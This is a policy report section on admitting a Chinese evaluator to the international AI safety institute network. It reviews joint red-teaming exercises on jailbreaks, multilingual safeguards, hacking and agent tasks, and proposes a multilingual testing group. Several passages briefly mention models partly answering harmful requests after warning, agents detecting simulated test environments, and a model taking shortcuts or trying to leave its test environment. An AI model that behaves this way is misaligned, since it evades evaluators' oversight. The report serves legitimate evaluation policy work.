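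Companies could object even where the law allows sharing. Adan and colleagues warned that a company might be less willing to let an evaluator test its models if it knew the results would be shared more widely. They advised against giving the whole Network, even with its current membership, early access to models or other sensitive company information. Detailed technical data could help others copy an advanced system, and some members have weaker cybersecurity than Britain and the United States.

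Suppose a company lets CAISI test a model a month before release, and CAISI finds the model unusually good at breaking into computer networks. CAISI writes a short summary for the other members, which the coordinator adds to the meeting papers. If a Chinese observer can open the file, a competitor may learn what the model can do and roughly when to expect it. Even a small chance of this could lead the company's lawyers to ask for a narrower agreement next time, which might exclude some tests, delay access or forbid CAISI to share anything. The Network's members would then know less about the models that worry them most.

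Companies are also cautious with one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The deal may have failed for reasons unrelated to secrecy, but it involved models that customers could already use, and unreleased models are far more sensitive.

The industry is otherwise fairly positive about outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by leading AI companies, says that outside assessment can bring valuable expertise "when implemented in appropriate contexts". By September 2026 key companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Members would not want to risk that access to give China an observer seat.

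An evaluator could reassure companies by promising in each testing agreement to keep their information out of any file an observer can open. The nuclear regulators in MDEP similarly used restricted areas of their online library. The evaluator could also ask for a company's consent before discussing its results with an observer present. But this would give companies a say over what governments discuss, and critics already complain that evaluators are too close to industry.

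It would be simpler to keep results on unreleased models out of the Network's common papers and share them only between evaluators that have the company's permission. A Chinese seat would then pose little additional risk to the companies. The smaller members would be worse off, because some have no testing agreements of their own and depend on what the British and Americans choose to tell them.

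## Working groups and joint tests: what a Chinese evaluator could do

A Chinese evaluator could still join plenty of technical work if unreleased models were kept out of the common papers. At meetings, its staff would mostly hear about work that others had finished, but in a working group they would read drafts that could still be changed, learn methods by using them, and help shape the result.

The Network's first joint testing exercise shows what evaluators can learn by taking part rather than only attending meetings. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean evaluators gave the same school maths problems to the same model. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and about 95% and 96% in the other two. The three teams met weekly, exchanged code and output logs, and traced the gap to how their software read the model's answers and how much space it gave the model to reason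 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After correction, the score in Singapore's test was 96.2%. The teams learned which settings to change, as well as the general lesson anyone at the next meeting could hear, that small differences in method matter.

A group also makes choices that determine the result. In 2025 the testers had to decide whether an AI agent behaves safely if it sends personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. A Chinese participant would have a say in such questions even without a vote on the final text.

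An observer seat would not automatically include such work. Ordinary observers at the ICH, for example, have no right to send experts to working groups. The network's members would have to include that right in China's terms, ideally for one project at a time, as Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024.

### The three joint exercises

The Network had published reports on three exercises by October 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses those reports to reconstruct what each member did.

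| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two AI agents for fraud and data leaks, two other models for hacking; all unnamed |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | The same without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi |
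| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hacking exercises | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking exercises |
| Leaders | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (hacking) |
| Others that ran models | None named | Australia | Australia, EU, France, South Korea |
| Members with other roles | Gave input, but not named | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | Canada, Japan, Kenya |

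Members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the February 2025 language tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was harmful and then partly answered it.

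The members also tested whether an AI model could replace human reviewers in scoring the answers. The model disagreed with the reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so the members concluded that people still had to check the scores.

The hacking tests that February went more smoothly than the 2024 pilot. The members agreed on prompts at the start and used the same British software, which saved time reviewing the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

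The July 2025 exercise was harder because agents use tools and take several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. These low rates overstate the danger because an agent had to complete harmless tasks as well as refuse harmful ones to pass, and in English agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

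In the hacking tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could process per attempt produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test machines turned up in 13 to 40% of failed attempts, so the scores may have understated what the models could do. These models are now old, but an evaluator can make the same mistakes when testing new ones.

Very little of this work needed privileged access. Every model the members named has published weights, and most of the tasks came from public benchmarks. The main exceptions were a hacking benchmark that France had developed internally, ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote for the exercise, and the closed models among those used in July 2025. The United States took no part in that exercise, but CAISI had put code for one of the hacking benchmarks online, and the testers used it. A Chinese evaluator could also have published code for the testers to use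 without taking part.

Canada and Kenya are the closest precedents for a Chinese observer. They translated tasks, judged the answers and wrote the analysis for their languages, while the lead evaluators kept control of the software and the scoring. Neither country has a documented role in running a model in any of the exercises. China could do substantive work on the same terms without access to another member's systems.

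### Tasks from least to most sensitive

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information into three groups: material to share by default, a grey area, and material for highly trusted partners only. It covers sharing within the existing Network, so members would have to be stricter with China. The ranking below draws on those groups, but its order and safeguards are this report's own judgement.

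| Task | What an observer would need | Security objection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Drafts and the right to comment | Hardly any | Publish the result |
| Incident definitions | Drafts and a place in the discussion | Real cases could expose a company's weaknesses | Use published or invented cases |
| Statistical practice | Drafts and sample data | Unpublished data could reveal a model's abilities | Use public or invented data |
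| Multilingual tests | Prompts, answers and a part in the scoring | Some answers are harmful, and logs may contain jailbreaks | Use released models; leave out new jailbreaks |
| Agent tests on released models | Tasks, tools and full logs | Logs can show how to build a more capable agent | Use simulated tools and a basic agent |
| Elicitation | Prompts, settings and records of failed attempts | Could improve a rival's models or help an attacker | Discuss published techniques only |
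| Cyber or biological capability | Test questions and detailed results | Could help someone plan an attack or make a weapon | Use public hacking benchmarks; otherwise share a summary at most |
| Unreleased models | Early access and the company's consent | Exposes company secrets and could help a competitor catch up | Probably none that would satisfy the company |

China could work on the first three tasks without running a model. For example, the group would have to decide how much damage counts as an incident and what it means for an AI system to "cause" that damage.

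Statistical practice is a useful subject for joint work. In the July 2025 exercise, each language had only 156 tasks, so a difference of two percentage points equalled about three tasks. In the hacking tests, repeating each task up to five times made the success rates more certain, but going from five to ten repetitions added little. A Chinese statistician could help turn such findings into guidance without seeing anything secret.

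Seah and colleagues describe agent tests that used simulated tools to prevent real harm. The simulated tools did not always behave like the real ones, and some agents detected the simulation. A test that is safe to share with a rival may therefore be less realistic.

Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's best performance, is sensitive because it can also improve the product. Suppose a tester finds that a model solves twice as many hacking puzzles when it writes a plan, checks each step and retries failed commands. A developer can build the same routine into its own agent. It can also train its next model on the successful attempts, so that the model works this way without special instructions. Even simple changes can matter. In the 2024 pilot, the same model scored 82.7 on the reading test with the American team's detailed prompts and 73.3 with the British team's basic ones. Chinese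 developers already know a lot about elicitation, so they would learn little from a general talk, but a record of everything that worked and failed on one difficult task could save them weeks.

Some tests of dangerous capabilities are safer to share than others. A Chinese tester can already download the public hacking benchmarks that the Network used. Biological tests are riskier to share because the questions themselves may contain dangerous knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak sensitive national security information to the other side. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biological evaluations proposes three tiers of reporting because even describing a test can draw attention to a way of misusing AI. A Chinese observer should have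 no more access to this work than the public does.

An observer from China has little prospect of joining tests of unreleased models for now. The American and British evaluators tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, NIST reported, but they did so outside the Network, so even most members had no part in the test.

### A one-year group on multilingual testing

Multilingual testing seems the best place to start, because it involves real testing work but does not require anyone to share secrets. Suppose the members set up a twelve-month group led by Singapore, with Australia, Canada, Japan and Kenya. In this example, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, joins as an observer on behalf of CnAISDA because, unlike the Shanghai laboratory, it is not mainly a model developer.

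The group tests whether two models with published weights, one Chinese and one from elsewhere, refuse harmful requests as reliably in Cantonese, Farsi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Malay and Mandarin as in English. The members limit the subjects to fraud, privacy and ordinary crime before CAICT joins, to avoid a dispute about "public order" during the test.

For each language, the responsible institution prepares 200 requests. It translates 100 from a common English list, which makes the scores comparable, and writes the other 100 from scratch. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation was not enough, partly because English names and foreign references remained in the translated prompts. A Mandarin speaker writing new requests could describe a scam that people in China encounter.

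Singapore supplies its open-source testing software, a scoring guide and the computing power. The other members supply test requests and native speakers to judge the answers. CAICT does the same for Mandarin and also hands over the full logs of its own test runs. Australia, which ran Mandarin tests in 2025, independently judges a sample of the Mandarin answers. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English judgements in a similar way that year.

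The main tests run in Singapore. CAICT repeats the Mandarin part on its own computers, which it can do because the software and the weights are public. If the two sets of scores differ, the teams compare logs, as the three evaluators did in the 2024 pilot. CAICT never needs an account on a member's internal system.

Everyone in the group sees the models' full answers to most of the requests. Anyone could produce similar answers by running the same models, so hiding them from CAICT would protect very little. Each institution sends 40 of its requests to Singapore alone, which reports only the scores. This keeps those requests from developers who might train on them. If a tester discovers a new jailbreak, the tester reports it to the model's developer and keeps it out of the group's files.

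Deciding who signs the report could cause more trouble than the testing. The members might not want a Chinese signature on the Network's conclusions, and CAICT would be unlikely to accept months of work without credit. In the earlier reports, individual evaluators signed the chapters on their languages. CAICT could likewise sign the Mandarin chapter, and the five members could sign the conclusions. If the members rejected its chapter, CAICT could publish its findings separately after 30 days.

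The group ends automatically after twelve months. Singapore closes the shared folder, the members publish the report with the common requests, and everyone keeps the reserved ones confidential. A second project would need a new decision. If the members suspended China mid-year, Australia could take over the Mandarin work and the project would continue.

A year would give the group time to tell both developers what it had found and then test their next versions, so the members could see whether the Chinese developer had fixed anything. This is slower than the Network's earlier pace, when it went from its first exercise to the results of its second in under three months.

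The group would be easier to set up without American staff because it would raise fewer questions under American export law. The United States would still have to tolerate a project that carried the Network's name, however. CAICT would also need Beijing's permission to send its logs abroad, which could take longer than writing the prompts.

### Harmless topics may teach members little

The group would be easy to defend on security grounds, but it may not be worth the effort. Members can already test Chinese models with published weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek, and they have their own Mandarin speakers. A project on Mandarin fraud prompts would reveal almost nothing about how Chinese institutions test the strongest models before release, or what happens when a test goes badly.

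The group would still have some value. In the July 2025 exercise, the AI judges were more lenient than human reviewers in most languages but stricter in Mandarin. More Mandarin reviewers could help show whether this difference came from the language or from the few people who reviewed the answers. Kenya also has an interest in whether Chinese models' safeguards work in Kiswahili.

Language tests can also give an early warning. Canada's evaluator found that agents often stopped partway through harmful tasks in Farsi because they couldn't use the translated tools, not because they had recognised the danger. It expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved. A model that looks safe in Kiswahili today may also be stopping because it lacks the ability to continue.

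Members would also learn whether CAICT met deadlines, admitted mistakes and respected the rules on reserved questions. But an institution has little reason to cheat on a harmless project, so good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would treat something valuable.

A second group could therefore test agents built on released models, including a recent Chinese one. CAICT could show the logs of a test in which the model took a shortcut or tried to leave its test environment, and a member could do the same with a model of its own. Members would learn far more about Chinese testing from this than from translation work. The logs would also be more sensitive for both sides, so they would probably want to start with older models.

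### What China should supply in return

If China joined as an observer with no duties, it would probably learn more than it contributed, at least at first, because the American, British and Singaporean evaluators have led most of the joint work. China's failure to report its oil stocks to the IEA suggests that members should not rely on goodwill.

Translations and reviewers would be a useful contribution, but members could get those from a university. They should also ask for things that only a Chinese evaluator can provide:

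- full logs from its own tests, including the failures
- a test set it has not published, as France supplied for the hacking tests in February 2025
- an account of how it tests Chinese models before release, with company secrets removed

The last of these would be the most valuable and is the least likely to be provided early. Members could accept the logs in return for the first project and ask for this last item before a second.

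Members could have CAICT and Singapore upload their Mandarin logs on the same day, with neither able to see the other's until both had arrived. Members would still have to check the quality of the logs, because an institution can meet a deadline with carelessly judged answers. Australia's independent sample would help them catch some of these.

A general rule that everyone must give as much as they receive would embarrass some members. The published reports credit the United States with only some input to the analysis in February 2025 and nothing that July, though they may leave out some contributions. A fairer rule would set duties for each project and apply them to everyone who joins.

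China would have demands of its own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues point out that Kenya wrote new tasks in 2025, but Singapore ran them and the scoring followed the lead evaluators' framework. They recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They are concerned with countries that lack computing power. China doesn't lack it, but Chinese officials could still quote the argument if members offered them only translation work.

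Members could easily meet part of that demand. In July 2025 France and South Korea ran their own variations of the main test, using other models and settings. CAICT could do the same with models with published weights, which it can run without members' agreement. Members would get another set of results to compare, as long as CAICT had to hand over the logs. They would find it harder to let CAICT lead part of a project, because the leader writes the scoring guide and so decides much of what counts as safe.
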